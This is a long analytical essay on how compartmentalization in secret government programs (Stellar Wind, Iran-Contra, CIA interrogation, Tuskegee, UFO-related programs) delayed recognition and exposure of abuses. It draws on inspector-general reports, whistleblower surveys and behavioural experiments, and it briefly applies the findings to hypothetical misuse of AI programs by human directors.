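On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to conduct some surveillance without court orders. The NSA intercepted international calls and emails when it had reason to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom by phone and email. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days.

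In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the President's Surveillance Program. In 2009 they issued the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* and a much longer classified report.

The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, and later his program manager could approve access to the compartment for the people who ran the program at the NSA, the CIA and the FBI. Hayden began by gathering 80 to 90 people in a conference room and explaining what the president had authorized. Everyone else, including lawyers, judges and inspectors, needed White House approval, which in practice meant convincing Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and David Addington, the vice president's counsel.

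Hundreds of operational staff joined the program. But by the end of 2003, only five Justice Department officials outside the FBI had been given access, according to *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2009). The deputy attorney general never got access, although the attorney general had asked for it. The NSA's own inspector general didn't get access until August 2002, according to the classified joint report by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community (2009). The program thus admitted many people who carried out the surveillance but very few who might say it was illegal. Gonzales told investigators that he wanted to limit access to essential people, and that extra lawyers added comparatively little because all lawyers will "have opinions."

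For each renewal, CIA analysts assessed the terrorist threat to the United States. At first they had not been read in and did not know what the assessments were for. After they finished, the CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, which a senior White House official had originally given him. It included a recommendation that the president authorize the surveillance. If a draft didn't make a compelling case, a CIA lawyer could send it back to the analysts for more threat information. Staff came to call the documents the "scary memos." The analysts who took over the work in later years knew its purpose.

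### One lawyer's analysis

From October 2001 until May 2003, the legal case for the Stellar Wind surveillance program depended on John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. Yoo's first opinion on it is dated November 2, 2001, four weeks after the surveillance was authorized.

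The office normally has other lawyers review each opinion, but no one there except Yoo had access to the program. Even his superior, Jay Bybee, didn't know Yoo was working on it. Secrecy can't fully explain this, because Bybee supervised Yoo's memos on the equally classified CIA interrogation program during the same period. The White House also kept the NSA's lawyers from reading Yoo's opinions, and Addington refused to show them to the NSA's inspector general.

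Later reviewers found several serious gaps in Yoo's legal analysis. Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly intended FISA to restrict the president's power to order surveillance for national security. But he didn't mention FISA's section on war, which allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. He also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a leading precedent on what a president may do in wartime without Congress. In that 1952 case, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

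His opinions also misdescribed some of what the NSA was collecting, so even a sound legal argument would not have covered that collection. Jack Goldsmith, who later headed the Office of Legal Counsel, thought the NSA might have caught the errors earlier if its lawyers had been allowed to read the opinions.

Attorney General Ashcroft's signature reassured others. Hayden took it to mean that the program was lawful, and Gonzales said it was also important for the cooperating private companies. Ashcroft signed about 20 times before other lawyers established that the legal analysis was flawed. In May 2004, he wrote that he had been certifying some of the activities under a misimpression of what they were. Each party relied on a check that someone else was supposed to have made, and compartmentalization prevented them from finding out how weak that check was.

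The Justice Department's inspector general called relying on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded that the lack of review had contributed to the errors. The inspector general also rejected the argument that secrecy had required using only one, since hundreds of operational staff already knew the secret and a few more lawyers would hardly have endangered it. Yoo, Ashcroft and Addington either declined to be interviewed or did not respond, so investigators could not fully explain why the White House chose this arrangement.

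Stellar Wind differed from a case of a director spying on political opponents because the dispute was over whether the president could lawfully authorize the program at all. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence that staff had intentionally misused it. From a sample taken in 2006, he concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the domestic phone numbers and addresses selected for interception had links to al-Qaeda, its associates or other international terrorist threats.

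### The lawyer who noticed a strange passage

James Baker headed the Justice Department office that applied to the FISA court for surveillance orders, but the White House hadn't told him about a program that bypassed the court. A few weeks after September 11, an FBI colleague stopped him outside the building and said, "There is something spooky going on." Several weeks later, Baker was reviewing an application when a passage about links between phone numbers "leapt out" at him because it didn't identify the source of the information in the usual way. The lawyer handling the application had asked the FBI about the source, and the FBI would say only that it was a "special collection."

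Baker refused to let the application go to the court. Daniel Levin, an aide to both Ashcroft and the FBI's director, then persuaded the White House to read Baker into the program, which it had done by January 2002. Baker immediately thought Yoo's memo was legally flawed and noticed that it omitted the steel case. But he was one of three people in the department who knew about the program, and he felt he had neither the staff nor the authority to challenge it. Baker had the right expertise and recognized a legal problem about three months after the program began, but no action followed for nearly two years.

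Baker had more success with the court. He believed it would be dishonest to submit applications based on Stellar Wind while hiding the program from the judges, but Ashcroft signed a memo directing him to do so for the time being. When a second application with the same odd wording came up, Baker consulted the department's ethics adviser and refused to sign. Levin took it to a judge's home instead and explained that it involved a special classified program, and the judge approved it without asking questions. Addington said Baker should be fired for insubordination.

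The White House soon relented and let one judge be told about the program. On January 31, 2002, officials briefed Royce Lamberth, the court's presiding judge, who required that applications containing Stellar Wind information come only to him. Until March 2004, Baker was the only person in his office who knew the reason, so he sometimes had to ask colleagues to change their applications but couldn't tell them why. He told them they didn't have to sign anything that made them uncomfortable, and he had to reassign some cases as a result.

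### March 2004

Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department lawyer, to take over his role. By August, Philbin was telling Ashcroft about problems with the opinions. Philbin persuaded Addington to give Goldsmith access to the program, and Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October. In December, Philbin and Goldsmith warned the White House that the program might not survive in its current form. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, gained access early in 2004 and agreed with them.

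Ashcroft agreed too, on March 4, and was hospitalized with severe pancreatitis later that day. Comey took over his powers and refused to certify the next renewal, which was due on March 11. On March 10 the White House briefed the Gang of Eight about the impasse without inviting anyone from the Justice Department to explain its objections. Gonzales said afterward that the consensus among the leaders was to continue, but three of the Democrats present later denied there had been a consensus.

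That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to the intensive care unit to get Ashcroft's signature. Comey had heard they were coming and got there first, with Goldsmith and Philbin close behind. Ashcroft told the visitors about his own legal concerns, then pointed to Comey and said that Comey was the attorney general now. The next morning Bush renewed the program anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the Justice Department.

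Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. FBI director Robert Mueller wrote one by hand at about 1:30 in the morning, saying that he would withdraw the FBI from the program. On March 12 Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller separately. Comey had the impression that no one had fully informed Bush of the department's concerns, although Bush's staff had known of them for weeks. On March 17 Bush agreed to change some of the program's activities and stop others.

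About ten months passed between Yoo's departure and the change. Philbin and Goldsmith succeeded where Baker had not, partly because reviewing Yoo's work was their job and partly because they could win over their superiors one at a time. By March the White House risked losing the leaders of both the Justice Department and the FBI. The Justice Department's inspector general thought this risk was probably a significant factor in the president's decision, but could not be certain without interviewing key White House officials.

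The public learned nothing of this, presumably because officials who think they have fixed a secret program have little reason to expose it. After the president dropped the activities that Goldsmith and Philbin considered unsupportable, they wrote a new 108-page opinion defending the rest. They argued that Congress had expressly authorized surveillance of al-Qaeda and its affiliates when it approved military force after September 11.

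### Thomas Tamm's inference

Thomas Tamm was a lawyer in Baker's office. Isikoff reported in Newsweek's *The Fed Who Blew the Whistle* (2008) that Tamm held a clearance for sensitive compartmented information. But no one had read him into Stellar Wind, and he didn't know what it did. He noticed that some surveillance applications got special treatment. According to disciplinary charges quoted in a reader's comment on Techdirt's *Administration Pursues Charges Against Another Whistleblower* (2016), only the attorney general could sign these applications and only the court's chief judge could receive them.

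This matches the procedure that Lamberth and Baker had set up to keep the program secret from the other judges. The compartment hid what the NSA was doing, but secrecy required the office to handle some of its ordinary paperwork in an odd way, and its lawyers could see that. Baker had first discovered the program similarly, from a sentence that didn't name its source. The CIA inspector general's staff had learned that CHAOS needed attention when CHAOS officers shut them out.

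Tamm asked about "the program," and colleagues told him it was probably illegal. emptywheel's *Silencing Whistleblowers 12 Years Later* (2016) quotes both the charges and Isikoff's article on this point. In Isikoff's version, Tamm went to two superiors, one of whom said, "I assume what they are doing is illegal." A colleague's guess didn't prove the program was illegal, and neither did the special procedure, since a lawful but very sensitive source could have required the same handling. Tamm therefore had weak evidence for his conclusion, even though Justice Department leaders with full access had come to agree with part of it.

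In the spring of 2004 Tamm called the New York Times from a pay phone in a Washington subway station. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau published their article on December 16, 2005, and attributed it to nearly a dozen current and former officials, so Tamm was one of several sources. The editors had held the story for about a year after the administration told them it would damage national security, so more than half of the delay between Tamm's call and publication was due to their decision rather than to compartmentalization.

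Bush confirmed the interception of international calls and emails the next day, but not the bulk collection of records. In 2009, the unclassified report still referred only to "Other Intelligence Activities." Snowden's leaks made the details public in 2013. Tamm identified himself in 2008. More than seven years later, the attorney disciplinary office in Washington charged him with revealing a client's secrets and failing to refer what he knew to higher officials, according to The Intercept's *Almost 12 Years After Calling a Reporter, DOJ Whistleblower Slapped With Ethics Charges* (2016).

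### Iran-Contra

No American whistleblower helped expose the Reagan administration's Iran-Contra affair. In October 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, kept the Contras supplied through private companies and donors. Separately, from August 1985 the administration let Israel send American missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and later sold weapons to Iran directly. North used some of the profits to pay for the Contra operation.

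By the summer of 1985, newspapers were reporting that Oliver North was helping the Contras, and members of Congress asked the White House about it. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, assured them that his staff was obeying the law. At a White House meeting in December 1985, Secretary of State George Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the arms sales to Iran, and Weinberger warned that they were illegal. In January 1986, President Reagan approved the sales in a written finding that also directed the CIA not to tell Congress.

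On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the Contras and captured Eugene Hasenfus, an American crew member who had parachuted out. He said he believed he was working for the CIA. On November 3 the Lebanese magazine *Ash-Shiraa* revealed the arms sales to Iran, using information from Iranians who opposed the contacts. Later that month, aides to the attorney general found a memo in North's files that connected the two operations, even though North had been shredding documents.

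Charles Allen, a CIA officer who followed the Iranian deals, had made the connection earlier. He knew that the Iranians were complaining about inflated prices and that some of the same middlemen were involved with the Contras. On October 1 he told the CIA's deputy director that he suspected someone had diverted the money. The people who could see both operations had good reason to be suspicious, but there were so few of them that the story first came out when a soldier shot down a Contra supply plane with a shoulder-fired missile.

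### How long each step took

| Program | Began | First known recognition | Public exposure | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation CHAOS | August 1967 | 1969 to 1971, by CIA officers (2 to 4 years) | December 1974 (3 to 5 years later) | A reporter with government sources |
| Stellar Wind | October 2001 | By January 2002, by James Baker (3 months) | December 2005 (nearly 4 years later) | Two reporters and about a dozen officials, including Tamm |
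| Contra supply | October 1984, when the ban took effect | Summer 1985, by reporters (about 10 months) | October 1986 (over a year later) | Nicaraguan soldiers |
| Arms sales to Iran | August 1985 | December 1985 at the latest, by Weinberger (4 months) | November 1986 (11 months later) | A Lebanese magazine |

The dates of recognition are rough. Some CIA officers who disliked CHAOS in 1969 may have objected because it intruded on their own responsibilities, not because they thought it was illegal, and someone may have recognized any of these abuses earlier without writing it down. Still, recognition took less than a year in three of the four cases, and exposure always came about a year or much longer after recognition. For CHAOS, recognition may have taken about as long as the wait from recognition to exposure.

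Compartments probably lengthened both periods because they limited how many people could recognize a problem and left those who did with few colleagues to consult and little proof. But Baker, Weinberger and the 14 CIA officers all saw that something was wrong, so the record doesn't support the idea that ignorance alone protected these programs. The programs continued because the people these insiders told had the power to continue them.

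### The abuses nobody discovered

All these cases became public, so they share the bias Hagen pointed out in Grimes's sample and probably make secrecy look less effective than it is.

Suppose officials abuse 100 secret programs. Half are leaky, with a 20% chance of exposure each year, and half are sealed, with a 1% chance. After ten years, about 45 of the leaky programs and 5 of the sealed ones have been exposed. A historian who knew of only these 50 abuses might conclude that abuses usually come out within a few years, even though the other 50 were still secret. The historian would see nearly the same record if there had been only 50 abusive programs, almost all of them leaky.

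Abuses that many people recognize are the most likely to come out, so CHAOS and Stellar Wind may well be unrepresentative. Each involved hundreds of informed people and left an enormous paper trail. A program with five knowing participants and no files would be much less likely to appear in a newspaper or an inspector general's report. Widespread recognition of the known abuses therefore can't show that recognition is common in compartmented programs.

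The public record is incomplete even for the known cases. The White House removed an 86-page section on assassination plots from the Rockefeller Commission's report before publication, according to HNN's *Gerald Ford White House Altered Rockefeller Commission Report in 1975*. The full 2009 report on Stellar Wind stayed entirely classified until a New York Times lawsuit forced the release of a redacted version, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Anyone studying Stellar Wind in 2010 would not have known about Baker's strange passage.

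A better estimate would require a search that didn't depend on leaks. Schlesinger's order came closest among these cases, because he asked every CIA employee to report any questionable activity, whether or not the press had heard of it. Much of what they reported was unknown to the public, which suggests that newspapers in early 1973 had revealed only a small part of the abuses. But the search covered one agency at one time and relied on employees' memories and honesty. It probably also missed things because Helms had ordered the destruction of the CIA's files on its secret drug experiments shortly before he left office that year. Auditors with full access to a random sample of secret programs could do better, though no government is known to have published the results of such an audit.

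Deterred abuses are even harder to count, because an official who considers an illegal plan and drops it for fear of exposure usually leaves no trace. The files on CHAOS contain a rare exception. In February 1968, two parts of the CIA proposed recruiting agents to penetrate the peace and Black Power movements inside the United States. Helms rejected the idea the following month, writing that the project would appear to exceed the CIA's jurisdiction and would cause widespread criticism when it became public, which he believed would eventually happen. His staff later used three agents in much the way he had forbidden, though he said he had not known about it.

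## Do insiders who see something wrong recognize it and speak up?

CHAOS and Stellar Wind continued after insiders complained, which supports an objection to the argument that compartmentalization protects abuses by keeping staff ignorant. If abuses continue even when many people know about them, they don't depend on ignorance, and showing staff a program's purpose would prevent very few of them.

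### The Tuskegee study

The Tuskegee syphilis study, one of the scandals in Grimes's data, is a good test of this objection because it had no compartments. The Public Health Service began the study in 1932 and recruited 399 Black men with syphilis, according to JTA's *Peter Buxtun, whistleblower who compared Tuskegee syphilis study to Nazi atrocities*. Doctors told the men they had "bad blood" and offered them free meals and burial insurance to keep them in the study. They later withheld penicillin from the men.

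Any doctor who read the journals could have known what was happening to the men, even though the men themselves didn't. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out that the study was not secret and that the researchers published their findings in a leading medical journal. They wrote about a dozen papers from 1936 on, some with "untreated" in the title.

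Almost no one complained about the syphilis study. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a heart specialist in Detroit, read one of its papers and wrote to the paper's authors that he was astounded to see doctors leave a potentially fatal disease untreated. One of them filed his letter with a note saying that it was the first of its kind and that she didn't plan to answer it. An official of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the agency that later ran the study, said in 2022 that American medicine had "completely accepted" it, according to The Standard's *Syphilis study whistleblower Peter Buxtun dies at 86*.

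Peter Buxtun, who traced sexually transmitted infections for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, learned about the Tuskegee syphilis study when he overheard an older colleague in the coffee room. He wrote to the CDC in 1966, and the next year officials summoned him to Atlanta and berated him for impertinence (Alabama Public Radio, 2024). After he wrote again, the CDC asked a panel of doctors in 1969 whether to end the study, and the panel recommended continuing it. Buxtun left for law school, and in 1972 he gave documents to a reporter at the Associated Press. Her colleague Jean Heller published the story on July 25, and the government ended the study that November. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Final Report* concluded in 1973 that the men should have received penicillin by 1953, when it became generally available.

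Very few of Buxtun's colleagues saw anything wrong with the Tuskegee study, according to The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller*. They knew the facts but didn't conclude that the study was abusive. Many white doctors of the time thought poor Black men were unlikely to seek treatment anyway, and the study had been running for so long that it seemed normal, much as the warning signs from the O-rings came to seem normal to NASA's engineers.

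Tuskegee therefore shows that openness within a profession isn't enough. The study ended within four months of the general public hearing about it, so it had lasted because the men themselves and people who didn't read medical journals didn't know what was happening. A secret program could have the same weakness even if it briefed all 500 of its staff. They would tend to share an employer, a mission and a view of the enemy, so they might all accept an abuse that a single outsider might recognize.

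### The CIA's interrogation program

The CIA's detention and interrogation program was secret, but many of the people who worked in its prisons saw what it did. *The SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (Miles, 2014) counts 119 known detainees. The agency used harsh methods on at least 39 of them, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) quotes written objections that staff made at the time.

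The CIA first used these methods in August 2002, on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. Within days, staff at the site told headquarters that he was unlikely to have new information about threats to the United States and that, in their collective opinion, "we should not go much further." Some had been moved to tears, and two or three would probably ask for a transfer if the interrogation went on, but headquarters told them to continue.

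Staff also questioned whether the methods were legal. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's Counterterrorism Center, replied that officials at the most senior levels had already vetted the guidelines, and he urged staff to keep speculation about legality out of their cables and emails. "Such language is not helpful," he wrote. Following his advice would have left fewer documents for a future investigator to find.

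In January 2003 the CIA's chief of interrogations objected to a plan to resume harsh methods on a prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. He called the program a "train wreck waiting to happen" in an email to colleagues and said he would retire rather than remain associated with it. The same month, the agency's inspector general opened a review, partly because some employees had told his office they were worried about human rights violations. After the inspector general finished the review in May 2004, CIA director George Tenet suspended the harsh methods. The agency resumed them that summer with new approval from the Justice Department.

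These employees recognized the problem and objected, some of them through the proper channel, and gained a pause of about two months. Their experience supports the objection that ignorance is not the main obstacle. But compartmentalization still shielded the program from people with more power. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that, at the White House's direction, the CIA did not brief the secretaries of state and defense on the details until September 2003. According to a CIA email from that July, the White House was worried that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack." Most of the committee's members heard about the harsh methods only on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush announced the program publicly.

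Even objections from very senior officials could fail. The CIA had videotaped some of the interrogations, and in November 2005, a week after the Washington Post revealed the secret prisons, Rodriguez had the tapes destroyed. Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* (2014) notes that the White House counsel and the Director of National Intelligence had opposed destroying them.

Republicans on the committee rejected much of the Senate study, and their *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014) called its analysis and conclusions problematic. The main disputes were about whether the interrogations produced useful intelligence and whether the CIA had misled others about them, not whether staff had sent these messages. In its response, the CIA largely agreed that it had mismanaged the program, according to PBS's *Senate, CIA agree interrogation program was mismanaged* (2014).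 The committee's staff worked from documents and didn't interview CIA officers, so the study probably misses doubts that people expressed only in conversation.

### How many federal employees report wrongdoing?

Famous cases can't show how often ordinary employees speak up. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects federal employees from unfair treatment, has surveyed them about wrongdoing since the early 1980s.

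| Year | Who answered | What they had seen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Federal employees | Illegal or wasteful activity | About 18% |
| 2010 | Federal employees | Illegal or wasteful activity | About 11% |
| 2010 | Federal employees | A prohibited personnel practice | 34% |
| 2016 | Federal employees | A prohibited personnel practice | 46% |
| 2026 | Americans in general | Unethical or illegal conduct at work | 22% |

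The shares depend heavily on what each survey asked. Prohibited personnel practices include nepotism and giving someone an unfair advantage in a competition for a job, which are much more common than the misuse of a secret program. *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices*, by the Merit Systems Protection Board, compares the board's surveys of 2010, 2016 and 2021, and the rise between the first two did not continue in 2021. The figure for Americans in general comes from *Trust @Work* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 people by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

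The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* found that about half of the employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in 1992 reported it, up from about 30% in 1983. Those who kept quiet most often said they thought nothing would be done. The Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) similarly found that employees in the 2010 survey cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about unpleasant consequences for themselves.

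Fear of negative consequences can also deter people from reporting, as 33% said it would in Outten & Golden's survey. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of the people who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. The share of all federal employees who perceived reprisals for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Growing number of federal employees report increase in discrimination and whistleblower reprisals* (2019).

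A reporting rate of one half is far above the 2% used in the earlier formula for objections. If half of those who recognized misuse reported it, a group of five would produce at least one objection 97% of the time instead of 10%. But if only one objection in ten succeeded, the group would stop the misuse only 23% of the time. On these figures, insiders who recognize misuse are more likely to report it than to succeed in stopping it when they do.

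The rate would surely be lower in a secret program. Telling a supervisor about a wasteful contract is much easier than accusing the supervisor of a crime, and the law on prohibited personnel practices doesn't cover the CIA, the NSA or the FBI as it covers other agencies. People who report wrongdoing may also remember it better than people who let it pass. The agencies that are supposed to respond have also changed since these surveys. The advocacy group PEER noted in *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (2025) that federal disclosures and complaints of retaliation were both rising, while the Trump administration had removed inspectors general and the leaders of the two main agencies that protect whistleblowers.

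### How compartments make silence easier

The most common reason employees stay silent is that they think nothing will be done, and compartments make that belief more reasonable. An employee with an ordinary complaint can try another manager, ask a colleague for support or consult a lawyer, but in a compartment those people may not be allowed to hear it. The employee also has less evidence to show, so an official can dismiss the complaint more easily.

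Suppose 100 people in an open program have good evidence of misuse and half of them report it, which makes 50 reports. If compartmentalization leaves only ten people with evidence and half of them still report it, the number falls to five. If their evidence is also so weak that only 10% of them report it, the number falls to one.

Compartments also give people an excuse not to find out how their work will be used. Goosen and his colleagues at Project Coast's laboratory preferred not to know who would receive their poisons. Economists have tested the choice not to know with a simple game about money.

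In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between two payments. One gave the participant $6 and a stranger $1, and the other gave each of them $5. Fourteen of 19 participants (74%) chose the equal split.

In another version, participants could see that they would get $6 or $5 but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of 32 didn't. Of the 16 participants who were facing the original choice, only six (38%) chose the equal split. Many people who would have split the money equally with full information took the extra dollar when they could avoid knowing what it cost the stranger.

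Another version of the experiment divided responsibility instead of hiding information. Two participants each chose between the same options, and the stranger got $1 only if both chose the unequal one, as Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) explains. Thirteen of 20 participants (65%) chose the unequal option, compared with 26% of those who decided alone. If participants are paired at random, both would choose it about 42% of the time, so in this small experiment, requiring two people to agree would have made the unfair result more likely than leaving the choice to one. A rule that two people must approve an action may therefore fail if each relies on the other to stop it.

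Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the hidden-information test with a double-blind design, in case participants had only been trying to look good to the experimenters, and confirmed the result. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Being able to stay ignorant reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points compared with being given the information.

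Medical Xpress (2023) quotes lead author Linh Vu of the University of Amsterdam, who compares the behavior to shoppers ignoring where products come from. People may avoid information to protect their self-image, but some are probably just inattentive or don't care.

Participants in these games risked about a dollar, could do only trivial harm to the stranger, and could learn the truth with one click. An engineer in a secret program who suspects that an AI system is reading politicians' messages might care far more about the answer, but could lose their career by looking for it. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how many insiders would avoid the truth. The games are better evidence that some people use uncertainty as an excuse, even when finding out costs nothing.

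Compartmentalization keeps the engineer ignorant whether or not they would choose to be, so it affects the 60% who would have clicked the button as well as the 40% who wouldn't. Colleagues can also make an excuse easier to believe. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it.

The 15.6-point effect also shows that openness has limits. Giving everyone the information changed the choice of about one person in six, when the fair choice cost a dollar. In a program of 500 people, one in six would be more than enough to produce objections, but people who object stand to lose much more than a dollar.

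### Suspicions about UFO programs

People who see only part of a program can also suspect an abuse that isn't there. In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee that the US government had run a decades-long program to recover and copy crashed craft of nonhuman origin and had hidden it from Congress. He had not worked in such a program, but said he had learned about it from more than 40 witnesses over four years while working for a Pentagon task force on UFO reports. He also said officials had denied him access to the program.

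The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates UFO reports for the Pentagon, interviewed about 30 people with related claims. AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) found no evidence of alien technology. In many cases the interviewees had named real classified programs but misunderstood their purpose. None had worked on those programs or had approved access to them.

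Some of the mistakes came from fragments of information. One interviewee had overheard a conversation about a military technology test at which "aliens" were supposedly watching, and AARO judged that he had misunderstood it. Another said a named officer had described touching an alien spacecraft. The officer denied this but recalled once touching an F-117 stealth fighter, which was secret in its early years and looked unlike any other aircraft.

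AARO's *UAP Records/Information Papers* reports that several interviewees also described a secret compartment called KONA BLUE that protected "non-human biologics." KONA BLUE was a proposal that the Department of Homeland Security never approved. Its supporters believed that the government was hiding alien technology and wanted a program to study it, so a document about the proposal could look like proof that the technology existed. In November 2026, the Pentagon released a similar document, a contractor's plan for an underground vault to hold "exotic material or tissue." CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault* (2026) reports that the contractor was still seeking the material.

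AARO thought much of the belief came from circular reporting, in which members of a small group repeated one another's claims until they seemed to have independent support. It also distinguished sincerity from reliability, since someone can honestly report what they saw or heard and still be wrong about what it meant.

UAP Investigations' *AARO Historical Record Report Vol. 1* reports that Grusch disputes the findings and says AARO lacked access to the programs he meant. AARO says every organization gave it unrestricted access. The Debrief criticized AARO for summarizing flawed past investigations instead of writing the detailed history that Congress had required. Nothing released since has confirmed Grusch's claims. *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026) reported in August that AARO still had no verifiable evidence of alien technology, although hundreds of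 sightings remained unexplained.

AARO did find one irregularity. In 2021, officials had expanded a secret intelligence program without sufficient justification to cover recovering and copying alien craft. The program never recovered any. Someone who complained that officials were misusing secrecy rules for that program would have been right, even if they also wrongly believed it had alien craft.

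### False briefings

The Pentagon caused some of the misunderstandings itself. The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025) reported that, for decades, some new commanders of highly classified Air Force programs received a picture of a flying saucer during their first briefing. They were told that they were joining an effort called Yankee Blue to copy the craft's technology, and that they must never mention the effort. Many never learned that the story was fake. One former officer was still terrified when investigators spoke to him, because someone had warned him that he could be jailed or executed for talking.

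Investigators didn't know whether the briefings were a prank, a test of loyalty or a deliberate deception. An official reportedly told the Director of National Intelligence that the briefings had misled "hundreds and hundreds of people." According to the Wall Street Journal, AARO left the episode out of its public report at the Air Force's request. A Pentagon spokeswoman acknowledged that AARO had found fake program materials about aliens, but said the office had omitted them because its investigation wasn't finished.

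The article says the defense secretary's office issued a memo in the spring of 2023 ordering an end to the practice. But The Black Vault's *Pentagon Denies Existence of “Yankee Blue” Memo Reported by Wall Street Journal* (2025) describes records requests that turned up neither the memo nor any briefing papers for the Director of National Intelligence. Air Force investigators found no records either. The spokeswoman's statement is therefore better evidence that fake materials existed than that hundreds of people believed them.

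If the account is broadly right, it weakens the case for relying on insiders to recognize misuse. These officers had been formally read in, but the briefing was false, and the secrecy rules discouraged them from checking it with anyone. A director could give staff a plausible but false purpose for an AI program in the same way. The officers thought they knew one of the most astonishing secrets in history, and some didn't tell even their spouses. But some may have seen nothing wrong in keeping the secret, so their silence doesn't necessarily mean they were suppressing an objection.

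The Air Force also kept real tests secret from the people who witnessed them. In 1967 Robert Salas was controlling ten nuclear missiles in Montana when a guard reported a glowing object over the gate and all ten went offline. AARO's investigators concluded that the Air Force had been testing whether an electromagnetic pulse like that of a nuclear explosion could disable the missiles. Nobody told Salas, and he still believes aliens intervened. He was right that officials had hidden something from him but, if the investigators are correct, wrong about what it was.

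### How often is a suspicion right?

A piece of information can be much more common in abusive programs than in lawful ones and still be weak evidence of abuse. Suppose 1% of secret programs are abusive, and an employee sees something troubling, such as an unexplained order to delete records, in 60% of the abusive programs and 10% of the lawful ones. Only about 6% of the programs where an employee sees something troubling would be abusive, because lawful programs are so much more common.

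Out of 1,000 programs, ten are abusive. Six of those ten produce the troubling fragment, but so do 99 of the 990 lawful programs. An employee who sees the fragment and concludes that the program is abusive is therefore right in 6 cases out of 105, or about 6% of the time. The fragment raises the probability of abuse nearly sixfold, but from only 1%.

More evidence changes this quickly. If a program can produce several such fragments independently of one another, the same percentages give these results:

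| Troubling fragments seen | Abusive programs, out of 10 | Lawful programs, out of 990 | Chance that the program is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 27% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 69% |

Three employees in different compartments might each have good reason to dismiss what they saw. Together they would have a strong case, but compartmentalization stops them from learning what the others saw. It also produces false alarms, because it stops people from finding the innocent explanation for something that looks suspicious.

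The fragments have to be independent, though. Three people who have heard the same rumor still have only one fragment, even if each thinks the others confirm it. The circular reporting that AARO found is an example of this mistake. Thomas Tamm's colleagues, who told him that Stellar Wind was probably illegal, may have been relying on the same odd paperwork he was.

The result also depends on how common abuse is. If 10% of programs were abusive, an employee who inferred abuse from a single fragment would be right 40% of the time. Nobody knows the true share. A director can also make the signs of abuse less reliable by making harmless programs look strange. If every lawful program used unexplained deletions and cover stories, employees could not use those signs to recognize abuse.

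A 6% chance of serious abuse is worth checking if an independent official can look at the program in confidence. Examining 105 programs to find six abuses is a reasonable amount of work for that official. Leaking to a newspaper on the same evidence would expose 99 lawful programs along with the six abusive ones. But an official who finds that 94% of complaints are unfounded may stop taking them seriously, and employees would then be right to expect that nothing will be done.

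### Which obstacle matters most?

In the abuses that have become public, inaction was usually a bigger obstacle to stopping them than ignorance among staff. Doctors could read about the Tuskegee study for 36 years before it ended, and CIA staff objected to the interrogations within days. Briefing a larger number of junior employees would probably have changed little in either case, but informing Powell or the public sooner might have changed a lot. Who is uninformed therefore matters more than how many people are.

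Only the people who chose to take part in a small, tightly sealed program understand its purpose, so the main obstacle there is probably that other insiders don't see the wrongdoing, though there isn't enough public evidence to confirm this. Insiders misreading what they see ranks third among the obstacles. It seldom protects an abusive program directly, but it makes true warnings harder to tell from false ones.

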